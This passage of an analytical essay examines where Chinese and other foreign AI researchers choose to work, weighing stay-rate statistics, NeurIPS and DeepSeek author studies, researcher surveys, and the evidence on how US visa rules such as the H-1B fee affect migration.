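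The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), a report to the president and Congress, gives the latest official stay rates. They show what share of people who held temporary visas when they received a doctorate in science or engineering were living in the United States in February 2023.

| Group | After about 5 years (doctorates of 2017–19) | After about 10 years (doctorates of 2012–14) |
|---|---|---|
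| All | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Chinese citizens | 83% | 85% |
| Indian citizens | 86% | 75% |
| Iranian citizens | 97% | 96% |
| South Korean citizens | 50% | 45% |
| European citizens | 63% | 57% |

The two columns describe different cohorts, so China's higher ten-year figure doesn't mean that people went home and came back. Only about half of South Koreans who earn doctorates in the United States are still there five years later, which fits South Korea's high retention rate.

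The official rate of 75 per cent for computer and mathematical sciences is lower than CSET's for AI, but it covers a broader category that includes statisticians and pure mathematicians. The report also doesn't break rates down by field and citizenship together, so CSET's figure of over 90 per cent is still the only one of these rates specific to Chinese AI doctorates.

NCSES (2025), the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, estimates that 32,650 of the 44,450 people in the whole group were still in the country after five years. Such estimates come from a survey that samples about a tenth of past graduates. Roughly 65 per cent of those sampled respond, and people who live abroad respond less often. If the statisticians' weighting doesn't fully correct for this, the true stay rates are lower.

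Doctoral graduates also tell the government whether they plan to stay in the United States. Among Chinese citizens, the share who planned to stay fell from 82.7 per cent of those who graduated in 2012–15 to 78.7 per cent in 2020–23, while the share who already had a definite job or postdoctoral post in the country rose from 49.4 to 60.1 per cent. American employers seem to have hired a larger share of them even though slightly fewer wanted to stay, or perhaps fewer expected the government to let them. Among all foreign doctorates in every subject, the share who intended to stay rose from 72.0 per cent in 2018 to 75.8 per cent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

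These high rates seem at first to conflict with a figure that spread widely in the summer of 2026, the share of Chinese students who return home. The Economist charted it, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, reposted the chart as evidence of a "massive policy failure". In the underlying Chinese government figures for 2025, 570,600 students left and 535,600 returned, a ratio of 94 per cent. TOP创新区研究院's *两个数字都是真的* (2026) ("Both numbers are true"), a commentary by a Chinese research group, points out that the students who returned in 2025 are not the ones who left that year. It estimates that a proper calculation would give 85 to 88 per cent.

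Its more important point is that the 94 per cent and the 83 per cent describe different people. American universities award about 5,300 science and engineering doctorates a year to Chinese citizens, under 1 per cent of the number of students who leave China annually. If all of them stayed in America for life, the ratio of one year's arrivals to the same year's departures would hardly change. Most of the students it covers were never going to become AI researchers. The ratio would also exceed 100 per cent in any year when departures fell sharply enough.

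A larger problem with the American rates is that they stop in early 2023. A report by the American Institute of Physics, summarised in 华侨网's *美国物理学博士毕业生离境比例创30年新高* (2026), found that new physics doctorates left the United States in 2025 at the highest rate in thirty years. Among non-citizens the rate nearly doubled in a year. The institute attributes the change to cuts in research funding and to visa policy, but it didn't ask graduates why they left. Physics depends more on public money than AI does, so departures among AI doctorates may not have risen in the same way. Until the next official survey appears, 83 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the current rate for Chinese graduates.

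### One hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang measured departures more directly. The 2019 NeurIPS sample contained 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working or studying at American institutions. In late 2025 they looked up all 100 and found that 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

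Losing thirteen people in a hundred over six years is a little over 2 per cent a year. That is low for a period that included the pandemic, the China Initiative and much talk of banning Chinese students. Because the sample is only a hundred people, the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. The group also leaves out everyone who had gone home before 2019, so its members had to some extent already decided to stay. The figure is therefore a better guide to researchers with established American careers than to new graduates.

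Of the eighty-seven who stayed in America, forty-one now work for American companies, and more than half of those forty-one are at the seven largest technology firms. Forty are professors at American universities, and the other six are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior positions at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. Only three of those who stayed in America founded one.

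One of the two founders in China is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. A return rate counts him the same as each of the other nine. If a small group drives progress at the frontier, as premise 1 states, a country could lose only a tenth of its foreign researchers and still lose the ones who matter most. But losing one such person is weak evidence that a country will lose another, and nobody could have picked Yang out of the hundred in 2019 with much confidence.

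Returnees account for little of the rise in China's retention rate. The 2019 sample contained about 180 people with Chinese first degrees, of whom about 66 were at Chinese institutions. Adding the ten who later returned raises retention from 37 to about 42 per cent, but the rate among 2025 authors was 69 per cent. Most of the gap must come from people who were not in the 2019 sample. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of the talented younger researchers are staying in China and never going to America, though they describe the data as limited. The figures above are consistent with this. If they are right, a policy aimed at keeping Chinese researchers who already live in the United States would affect a group that is mostly staying anyway.

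### DeepSeek's authors

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 study of DeepSeek seems to show the opposite. Johnston and Zegart could trace affiliations for 271 of the 356 authors, and 145 of them (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved internationally, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has a retention problem and that its institutions "train researchers who leave".

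The return rates of 70 per cent and 10 per cent are compatible because the two studies chose their people in different ways. Sheehan and Zhuang started with everyone in a sample who was in America and looked at where they went. Johnston and Zegart started with a list of authors from a company in China, so most of the people they could find had already returned.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States and 100 return. A company in Hangzhou hires 21 of the returnees, and its papers also name 9 researchers working abroad, perhaps former interns or outside collaborators. Anyone who studies the company's authors will find 30 people with foreign experience, of whom 21, or 70 per cent, ended up in China, although the true return rate is 10 per cent. If 500 had returned, the company would still need 21 people and still have 9 abroad, so the study would again find 70 per cent, although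 the true rate would be 50. The figure depends on whom the company hires and would be much the same whatever the true rate was. Calculating a return rate requires counting the people who stayed in America, and a Chinese company's papers name hardly any of them.

A list of OpenAI's staff would have the same problem in reverse, suggesting that almost every Chinese researcher who goes to America stays.

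DeepSeek's author list is good evidence that a leading Chinese company depends only partly on people with foreign training. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven of the company's main papers have never had a recorded affiliation outside China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found a similar pattern in the company's first five papers, where 111 of 201 traceable authors had been only at Chinese institutions. These figures support their conclusion that China can now produce frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. They also fit the decomposition, in which half of China's gain came from home production.

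The earlier study shows that many of the American links were slight. Forty-nine authors had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year, which might be a visiting studentship. Only nine had stayed for five years or longer, and three of those were still affiliated with one. It would be a stretch to say that America trained the other 40 in the way it trained Yang Zhilin.

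Some of the links may not exist, because both studies rely on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that groups them by author and can confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and a firm called Health First among the current American employers of DeepSeek's authors. These could be collaborators in medicine, but namesakes seem more likely. Economists who tested OpenAlex's author records against researchers' own entries in a public registry found many errors. When they matched American dissertations to papers by name alone, only about 6 per cent of the candidate matches for East Asian names were correct. Such errors would tend to add foreign careers to the records of people who never left China, so the true share of home-grown authors at DeepSeek may be higher than 53.5 per cent.

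### What a country loses when a scientist leaves

If Premise 2 is right that a country gains mainly from the researchers who work inside it, the United States loses most of the value of a doctoral graduate who leaves. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the study that tested the OpenAlex records, began with roughly 800,000 science and engineering dissertations from American universities between 1980 and 2019. The economists trained a machine-learning model to match the graduates to their later papers, using text, citations and co-authors as well as names, and took each person's country from the affiliations on those papers. They counted a graduate as having left once foreign affiliations outnumbered American ones for two years in a row.

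About 10 per cent had left within five years, 20 per cent within ten and 25 per cent within fifteen. These rates have been fairly steady for decades. Among graduates of 2000–2009, between 20 and 30 per cent of those with AI-related dissertations left within fifteen years, compared with under 20 per cent in biotechnology and almost a third in quantum science. Those AI graduates finished before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s and the high salaries that came with it, so today's AI graduates may behave differently.

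These are shares of all graduates, including Americans. Foreigners have made up 40 to 45 per cent of graduates since the early 1990s. If every leaver were foreign, about a quarter of foreign graduates would have left after five years, close to the official survey's 27 per cent. After ten years nearly half would have left, but the survey's figure is only 32 per cent. Part of the difference is that some leavers are American citizens. The study also includes only graduates with at least five matched papers, so it omits those who join an American company and stop publishing, most of whom stayed in the country. In AI, where CSET found that about 60 per cent of graduates go to companies, this probably makes departures look more common than they are.

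Shvadron and colleagues used patents to find out who benefits from the work of those who leave. A patent often cites the scientific papers behind the invention, and its owner is usually a company in a known country. Owners in the United States made about 70 per cent of the world's patent citations to papers that leavers wrote before they left, and 50 per cent of citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The share of the country they moved to rose from about 2 to about 10 per cent.

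The fall of twenty points is evidence for premise 2, because the same scientists' work is less useful to American firms after they leave. But the remaining 50 per cent is evidence against a strong version of the premise. American firms still cite a leaver's new work five times as often as firms in her new country do, and as often as firms in all other countries combined. Shvadron and colleagues conclude that the United States benefits from training foreign scientists even when they leave.

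That conclusion is only partly right. The American share of patent citations to foreign science in general is also half. By this measure, an American-trained scientist who has emigrated is no more useful to American firms than one who trained abroad and never came to the United States. America benefits from the emigrant's later work because its industry is large and skilled enough to use good science from anywhere. American training may have made her a better scientist, but that would benefit every country where her papers are read.

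The study is more about absolute benefit than rank. Before a scientist leaves, the American share of citations is about 35 times that of her future country, and afterwards it is 5 times. America keeps a large lead either way, but the smaller gap would be more worrying to a country that cares about its distance from one particular rival, to a degree that depends on the rival. Half of recent emigrants go to Asia, and China takes 40 per cent of those who choose East or South Asia, so about one leaver in five goes there. The 10 per cent average for destination countries therefore mostly reflects places such as Canada, South Korea and European countries. China's share could well be higher, because it has far more companies able to use a returning scientist's work than most of those places.

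Those who stay are somewhat better scientists on average. In their first five years after graduating, they publish 2.5 per cent more papers than those who leave, with 10.4 per cent more patent citations per paper. This may be because America keeps the stronger graduates, but Shvadron and colleagues can't rule out that working there makes people more productive. The Hoover Institution found that DeepSeek's authors with American experience are the most accomplished in the company, with an average of 4,108 citations, but it compared them with colleagues who never went to America, so the finding doesn't show whether China gets better people than America keeps.

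Patents are also an imperfect guide to AI. They cite published papers, the part of a researcher's knowledge that crosses borders most easily. If American firms use a scientist's published work less after she moves abroad, they presumably lose more of her unpublished know-how. That loss is likely to affect a frontier lab before it shows up in patent data, since several years may pass between a paper and the patents that cite it.

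## Why researchers prefer one country to another

Stay rates and net flows record where researchers end up, which may not be where they wanted to be. Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they would choose, from revealed preference, what their choices show given the options they had. A researcher who takes a job reveals that she preferred it to the others open to her, but not how she ranked it against jobs she couldn't take, for example because she was refused a visa. A constraint like this can produce the same move as a preference.

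Suppose two Chinese researchers, Lin and Zhao, finish doctorates at Stanford and start work in Shanghai in the same month. Lin had accepted a job in California, but the American government refused him a visa. Zhao had the same offer and was allowed to take it, but she turned it down. Both lower the American stay rate by the same amount. Zhao's choice shows that she preferred the Shanghai job to the Californian one, while Lin's shows only that he preferred Shanghai to his remaining options. If he also had an offer from Toronto, he seems to prefer China to Canada, but his return is not evidence that he prefers China to the United States.

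Even Zhao's choice is limited evidence of which country she prefers, because she compared two packages, each with its own salary, colleagues and distance from her parents. If the Shanghai company offered her a team to lead and the Californian one offered a junior post, she might have chosen California with the ranks reversed. A job that depends on a temporary visa is also worth less to her than to an American colleague, so visa rules may have influenced her even though nobody refused her anything. In the data, students who don't apply because they expect a refusal look the same as students who never wanted to leave.

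Surveys can ask people about options they don't have. Their weakness is that an answer costs nothing, and it depends on the question.

### Two surveys from 2019

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 replied, including 209 living in the United States and only 21 in China. Respondents chose from a list the countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to" for work or study within three years. Among those living elsewhere, 58 per cent named the United States, 35 per cent Britain, 28 per cent Canada, 25 per cent Switzerland and 16 per cent France.

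Between 53 and 84 per cent of researchers named America as a country they might move to, depending on where they had studied. Other countries attracted mainly people with a connection to them. France and Switzerland appealed most to researchers with first degrees from elsewhere in Europe, and 53 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees thought they might move to China, which few others considered.

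Answers to the question reflect both where researchers want to live and where they expect to find work. A researcher who wants to live in Zurich but expects no job there would leave Switzerland unticked. The list of countries also omitted India and Germany, so an Indian researcher in Seattle who planned to go home had to type "India" into a box marked "other". The survey is therefore much more informative about Chinese researchers' ties to home than about Indian researchers' ties.

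Later moves give a rough check on the survey answers. If 53 per cent of Chinese-educated researchers had at least a 25 per cent chance of moving to China, at least 13 per cent should have moved within three years. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and six years later ten had moved to China. The two groups are not identical, and a true rate of 13 per cent or more could produce ten moves in a sample of 100 by chance. Still, the respondents probably overestimated how likely they were to move, or the pandemic stopped them, since China did not fully reopen its borders until 2023.

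The second survey was of people who had already chosen a country. For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot wrote to 2,325 people with recent AI doctorates from twenty leading American universities, and 254 replied between November 2019 and January 2020. Aiken and her colleagues asked the 43 who worked outside the United States to give their reasons for leaving in their own words, and later to rate a list of reasons.

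| Reason for leaving the United States | Named it in their own words | Rated it "extremely relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 50% | 57% |
| Research or job opportunities abroad | 35% | 60% |
| Immigration problems | 23% | 33% |

Family is the most consistent of the three reasons, since about half of the leavers mentioned it without being prompted. The share citing opportunities abroad rose from about a third to three fifths once people saw that reason on a list. With 43 respondents, though, each percentage could be off by about fifteen points, and the 23 per cent who named immigration are ten people.

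Twenty-four of these 43 leavers worked in a country where they were not citizens, so at most 19 had gone home. The survey also hardly reached China. Its organisers looked up e-mail addresses by hand, and 17 per cent of the graduates whose addresses they could not find worked in China, compared with 1 per cent of those whose addresses they found. The survey is therefore fair evidence of why people with AI PhDs move from the United States to countries such as Britain, but almost none of why they move to China. It does show that 15 of its 21 Chinese-born respondents saw some likelihood of returning to China at some point in their careers.

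Among the foreigners who had stayed in America, 60 per cent had met significant difficulties with the immigration system. More than three quarters of those, or nearly half of all the non-citizens working in the country, said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Yet 74 per cent of the temporary residents planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that counts complaints as departures.

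### Newer evidence

Both surveys are out of date, having been done before the pandemic, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. More recently, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the American government began cutting science funding in early 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points from six months earlier. The comparison seems to rest on respondents' memory of how they felt then, and people who have just had bad news may remember the past as better than it was. The cuts also fell hardest on biomedicine. The government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from its health and science agencies, whereas companies fund much AI research. The survey shows that stated intentions can change a lot in half a year, which matters for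 premise 4, but not that AI researchers' intentions changed as much.

KrASIA published interviews with Chinese students at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego. A Princeton student who was thinking of joining ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said that China also offered frontier work in AI. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 70 per cent of the AI researchers in their circle stayed in America and 30 per cent went back to China. That return rate is three times the rate among Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers, but it is one student's impression of a single, younger group.

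### Colleagues and pay

In the conference survey, 91 per cent of respondents called good professional opportunities important to a decision about moving. The next most common answers were lifestyle and culture (79 per cent), the destination's political climate (66 per cent) and personal relations there (60 per cent). Ease of immigration or incentives to move mattered to 47 per cent. Professional opportunity also brings people to America in the first place. In CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, which draws on the 254 doctoral graduates, 82 per cent gave the quality of education as a top reason for choosing an American doctorate and 48 per cent gave future jobs.

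Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked, so the 91 per cent figure for "professional opportunities" shows only that nearly everyone cares about the job, not that it matters more to them than caring for a sick parent, for example. "Professional opportunities" also covers colleagues, projects, computing power, rank and probably salary, which wasn't a separate option. Aiken and colleagues did list salary separately, and respondents who stayed in the United States chose it more often than being near family and friends. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they moved for the money.

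### Family and language

Family is the best-documented motive among those who leave, but it is hard to separate from visas. Of the foreigners in the doctoral survey who had trouble with American immigration, 44 per cent traced it at least partly to the visa of a spouse or relative. A researcher whose wife cannot work in California may truthfully say that he went home for family reasons, even though a different visa rule might have kept him there.

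Language can also give Chinese researchers a reason to stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that a Chinese researcher can now do pathbreaking work without crossing an ocean and "operating in a second language". Fifteen years ago, reaching the frontier required both, which is often no longer the case.

### National loyalty

Neither survey offered "I want to help my country" as an answer to the questions described above, so respondents who felt that way had to write it under "other" or include it in "lifestyle and culture". The results therefore don't show that loyalty is a weak motive, and there is equally little survey evidence that patriotism brings Chinese researchers home.

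The Chinese government evidently thinks that a sense of loyalty can help bring researchers home. *China in Transition*, published by RIETI, a Japanese government-backed research institute, describes how Beijing has appealed to returnees' cultural identity and their wish to take part in national development, alongside the special payments it has offered since launching the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. When someone who received both the appeals and the money returns, it is unclear which of them worked.

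Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. KrASIA quotes a Chinese student at the University of Florida who was working on sensors with military uses and considering whether to seek American permanent residence and join an American defence company. The student was worried about the tense atmosphere towards China.

### Suspicion and discrimination

Many Chinese researchers in the United States have felt distrusted. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identify as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of friends. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* notes that some scientists who went back to China gave the enforcement of espionage laws as their reason.

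It is less clear how many left because of it. The 42 per cent covers all academic subjects, and most of Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred stayed throughout the period. Scientists also began returning to China before the China Initiative of 2018. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, counts 31 returnees in 2004, 1,409 in 2022 and nearly 10,000 in total. Somewhat more than half came from the United States. The several thousand others came from countries with no China Initiative, so American suspicion cannot explain their decisions, though it may well have hurried the return of those who came from the United States.

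SCCEI also found that between 2003 and 2022, the best-performing Chinese scientists in America became about three percentage points more likely to return to China than weaker ones. The best performers generally have the most job offers and the easiest route to a visa, so if constraints on staying drove most returns, one would expect weaker scientists to return at higher rates. But China's recruiters also pay the best scientists the most, and famous scientists may attract more attention from investigators. These figures cover the natural sciences in general, and AI may differ.

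### Yao Shunyu and Wu Yonghui

Two well-known AI researchers have recently moved from an American frontier lab to a Chinese company. Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in August 2024, where he led the development of its first AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In December 2025 Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. He explained his move on stage at a Tencent conference on 5 June 2026.

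According to 凤凰网's *姚顺雨正面回应为何选择加入腾讯* (2026) ("Yao Shunyu answers why he chose Tencent"), Yao's most important reason for joining was Tencent's culture. He found its leaders candid about what they did badly, and he thought the company ran on trust where others ran on performance metrics. *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds another reason. Yao compared today's methods of training models to a hammer that fits any nail. The hard part now, he said, is finding good problems, and Tencent has plenty because it has many products. He also wanted to build a long-term organisation in China devoted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can.

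His answer is mostly about the job and mentions the country only in the last part. He didn't mention patriotism, pay or visas, but he was answering a Tencent executive at a Tencent event, six months after taking the job. Anyone in that position would praise the employer, and few would bring up salary or visa trouble. "In China" may have expressed strong feeling about the country, or it may only have referred to where Tencent is.

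His choice is better evidence of his preferences than his words. He already had a job at OpenAI, so he could presumably have stayed, which makes his case more like Zhao's than Lin's. By moving, he showed that he preferred Tencent's offer as a whole, which included a promotion from research scientist to head of the company's work on language models.

Wu Yonghui gave no such explanation. He was the first author of Google's 2016 paper on its neural translation system. In February 2025 he moved from Google DeepMind to ByteDance to lead its research on foundation models, according to *字节跳动组织调整* (2026), an article on ByteDance's organisation by the Chinese business site Huxiu. TMTPost's *字节Seed大重组* reports that by October 2026 he had led a large restructuring of Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's models. Yonglong Tian went from OpenAI to Tencent to head its multimodal models, which handle images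 and sound as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

All three gained authority by moving. A researcher at OpenAI or Google works among hundreds of others who are as good, while a Chinese company that is behind will put the same person in charge of a laboratory. That could motivate an ambitious researcher of any nationality, but it is not among the stated reasons. Journalists also chose these cases because they were striking, and a researcher who turned down Tencent and stayed in San Francisco would not have made the news.

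### Attachment or opportunity

According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes the shift towards China as both a push and a pull. But his data only count moves, and two quite different explanations of why researchers moved would fit them.

One explanation is that many Chinese researchers always wanted to live in China and put up with California for the work. Another is that they care mainly about the work and have no strong preference between countries, and China now has some of the best work. The Princeton student's remark could support either explanation.

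The two accounts can both be right. Suppose that family, language and loyalty pull Chinese researchers abroad towards home, and that the strength of this pull is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the work in America is better by 8 points, the fifth whose pull exceeds 8 go home. If Chinese laboratories improve until the gap is 5, half go home. Better work in China explains the whole increase, because nobody's attachment has changed. But attachment explains why the researchers who go are Chinese, since a French researcher with no pull towards China stays away at either gap. Growing suspicion in America has the same effect as a narrower gap.

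There is evidence that both opportunity and attachment to country or family matter. Opportunity seems to have helped raise the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working in China from 37 to 69 per cent between 2019 and 2025, a period in which Chinese models came close to American ones. Attachment is unlikely to have grown fast enough to explain that rise by itself.

Ties to a country matter too, since the chance to do good research has drawn few people to China who had no ties there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 poll of 2,314 readers of *Nature*, most of them scientists in America and Europe. More than 60 per cent expected the best biological and physical science to be done in China by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would move there. China has since added a visa for scientists and generous grants, but The Straits Times reports that it still struggles to recruit foreigners.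 Of the roughly 4,400 researchers in the Carnegie sample with first degrees from outside China, about 100, or 2 per cent, work in China.

"Attachment" here still covers both loyalty to a country and the wish to be near parents, friends and familiar food and to speak one's own language easily. The difference matters for premise 3, because someone who moved to be near her mother might move back when her circumstances change, and may not care which country leads in AI. Researchers who work in one country for a company from the other could help to separate these motives, because each motive predicts a different choice when pay and rank are equal. Microsoft, for example, has AI laboratories in Beijing, and ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle.

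| Main motive of a Chinese researcher | Microsoft in Beijing | ByteDance in San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| Family and language | Attractive | No better than other jobs in California |
| Helping China's AI industry | Unattractive | Attractive |
| Escaping American suspicion | Attractive | Unattractive |
| The best work | Depends on the project and the compute | Depends on the project and the compute |

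The Princeton student had heard a rumor that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as colleagues in America, and concluded that it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. This is the reasoning in the bottom row, but the student had already begun to lean towards China and distrusted the American government.

One student's choice proves little. Companies have better evidence, because they know which candidates received offers in both countries, on what terms, and which offer each one refused. A survey could approximate these records by asking researchers to choose between pairs of invented job offers that vary at random in country, employer, pay, computing power and distance from family. The answers would still be stated preferences, but they could be used to estimate how much each motive matters in terms of salary, such as how much extra a Chinese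 researcher in California would want before giving up a job in her parents' city. Giving the same survey to Chinese researchers in Britain or Canada would help to isolate the effect of American suspicion, since they would have most of the same ties to home and far less reason to fear the US government.

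## What visa rules change

Premise 4 is that policy can change where researchers work. It obviously does in the case of Lin, the imaginary Stanford graduate whom the American government refused a visa. It is much harder to say how many researchers are in Lin's position, because governments rewrote their entry rules in the same few years that Chinese AI companies raised pay, the American government cut research budgets and Chinese laboratories caught up. Any of these changes could have led researchers to return home.

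### The rules and their legal status

A proclamation that President Trump issued on 29 May 2020 bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department has not published its list of institutions, so applicants cannot always tell beforehand whether the rule covers them. President Biden kept the proclamation, and it still appears to be in force. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

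A second proclamation, of 19 September 2025, charged employers $100,000 for a new H-1B petition, which had previously cost a few thousand dollars. The government soon explained that the fee applied to workers who were abroad. Foreign students already in the country could switch to an H-1B without it, so it mostly did not apply to foreign AI researchers, who usually arrive as students.

Courts have mostly ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Mehta, in *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, reports that an appeals court in Boston refused in July to restore the fee because the government had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority.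 Ramesh (2026), in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, describes a second judge's ruling against the fee, around the start of October, that cited the way the government had made the rule.

By then the administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, this time as an ordinary regulation, Stan reported in late September. The Department of Homeland Security must invite public comment before making the rule final, which should answer a complaint about procedure. Whether the government may legally charge that much is a separate question.

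For AI researchers, a change to Optional Practical Training would matter more than either fee, because most foreign graduates start work through that programme. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the administration was considering a $100,000 fee for the programme too.

Other countries have opened new visa routes. China created the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology on 1 October 2025. Applicants need a degree in a scientific or technical subject from a recognised university, or a teaching or research post at one, but they don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. Britain's Global Talent visa, introduced in 2020, also requires no job offer, and scientists who receive it can settle permanently after three years. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to people who held American H-1B visas, and they applied for all 10,000 places within two days. This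 is good evidence that many H-1B holders wanted an alternative, but applications cost little and don't show that anyone moved.

### What would show that a rule caused a move

If fewer researchers arrive after a government tightens a visa rule, the rule may be responsible, or something else may have happened at the same time. Telling which requires comparing the affected researchers with people in the same position who weren't subject to the rule. Such evidence comes in roughly three grades.

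Evidence on the effects of a visa rule is strong when chance decides whom the rule affects. For example, when companies request more H-1B visas than the law allows, the government holds a lottery, so winners and losers differ only by luck. Evidence is moderate when it compares an affected group with a similar unaffected group whose numbers followed the same trend before the rule. Simple before-and-after comparisons and surveys of what people say they would do are weak evidence.

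The 2020 proclamation shows why the grades matter. It took effect in the first months of the pandemic, when almost nobody could travel, so a fall in Chinese students that year doesn't show what the rule did. One could instead compare graduates of Chinese universities with military links, such as Harbin Institute of Technology, with graduates of equally selective ones without them, such as Fudan, because the pandemic affected both groups and the proclamation affected mainly the first. The Carnegie figures on NeurIPS authors can't be used for this comparison because they count China as a single origin.

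There is also evidence that the decline began before the proclamation. *Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely, relative to other students, to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The Chinese students also became more likely to choose other English-speaking countries. This is fair evidence that something about the United States put them off, since a pull from China alone would not send them to Britain or Australia. But the study concerns the general worsening of relations between the two governments, and visa rules were only part of that.

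By this standard, the evidence is weak for Ma and Yang's explanation that Chinese retention later rose because jobs were plentiful at home and American rules were tighter. The News International quotes Ma calling China's AI industry "formidable", and according to Stan, Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. Pay and visas changed together, and a headcount every three years can't separate their effects.

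Strict entry rules can even reduce the number of people who leave. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers in the United States avoid travelling abroad for fear that officials will not let them back in. A researcher who would like to spend two years at a Beijing laboratory and then return to Boston may decide the risk is too great and stay. A high stay rate can therefore be partly due to researchers' fear of being refused re-entry.

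### Fewer researchers moving to America

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the final year alone.

Roughly half of the decline took place over the seven years from 2017 to 2024, under two presidents, and the other half in a single year. If the 2017 figure is 100, the 2025 figure is 11, which is a fifth of the previous year's, so the 2024 figure was about 55. The $100,000 fee can't explain much of the 2025 drop, because the government introduced it in late September of that year and exempted most people already in the country.

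The chart behind these numbers shows net flows, which are arrivals minus departures. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 500 leave, for a net gain of 500. If 900 arrive the next year and 800 leave, the net gain falls by 80 per cent, to 100, although arrivals fall by only 10 per cent. The actual drop could have come mainly from more departures, as in this example, from a collapse in arrivals, or from some mix of the two. A visa rule would explain a collapse in arrivals far better than a rise in departures.

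Stanford HAI counts authors and inventors, so a move presumably enters the data only when a person publishes or patents from a new address. Someone who moved in the autumn of 2025 may not do so until 2026. If the last year is therefore incomplete, every country's flow will look closer to zero than it was. India's large net loss shrank towards the end of the series, which could mean that fewer Indians left for America or that some moves hadn't been recorded yet. The fall is too large to dismiss, and the United States still had the largest net gain of the 19 countries in the chart. But this is a before-and-after comparison and Stanford HAI gives no cause, so it is weak evidence about visa rules.

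### Physics graduates

The figures for physics doctorates are better evidence, because they include American citizens as a comparison group. Each winter the American Institute of Physics checks how many of the previous year's graduates have left the US. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of non-citizens who graduated in 2025 had left, nearly double the share a year earlier. Among citizens the share was 12 or 13 per cent, up from 9 per cent a year earlier and 5 per cent the year before that.

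American citizens lost research funding just as foreigners did, but they don't need visas to stay. If funding cuts and pessimism raised the share leaving by three or four percentage points in both groups, then about ten points of the fourteen-point increase among foreigners came from something that affected only them, and visa policy is the obvious candidate.

Foreign graduates could, however, react more strongly than Americans to the same cuts. An American whose postdoctoral job disappears can keep looking, while a foreigner on a temporary visa has a limited time to find work. If so, the rules mattered only because the government was also cutting budgets, and the old rules would have had the same effect. The government had not withdrawn practical training either, which 82 per cent of the foreign physicists and astronomers who stayed after graduating in 2023 and 2024 had used. Graduates who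 left because of visa policy must mostly have been reacting to changes they feared.

The share of citizens leaving had also been rising before the new administration could have had much influence, and foreigners had left at nearly the 2025 rate at other times in the past thirty years. The economist Dan Gross, quoted by Zhang, thinks another year or two of data will be needed. The comparison is fair evidence that something specific to foreigners drove many of them out in 2025, but it doesn't show that a particular rule was responsible, and it covers physics rather than AI.

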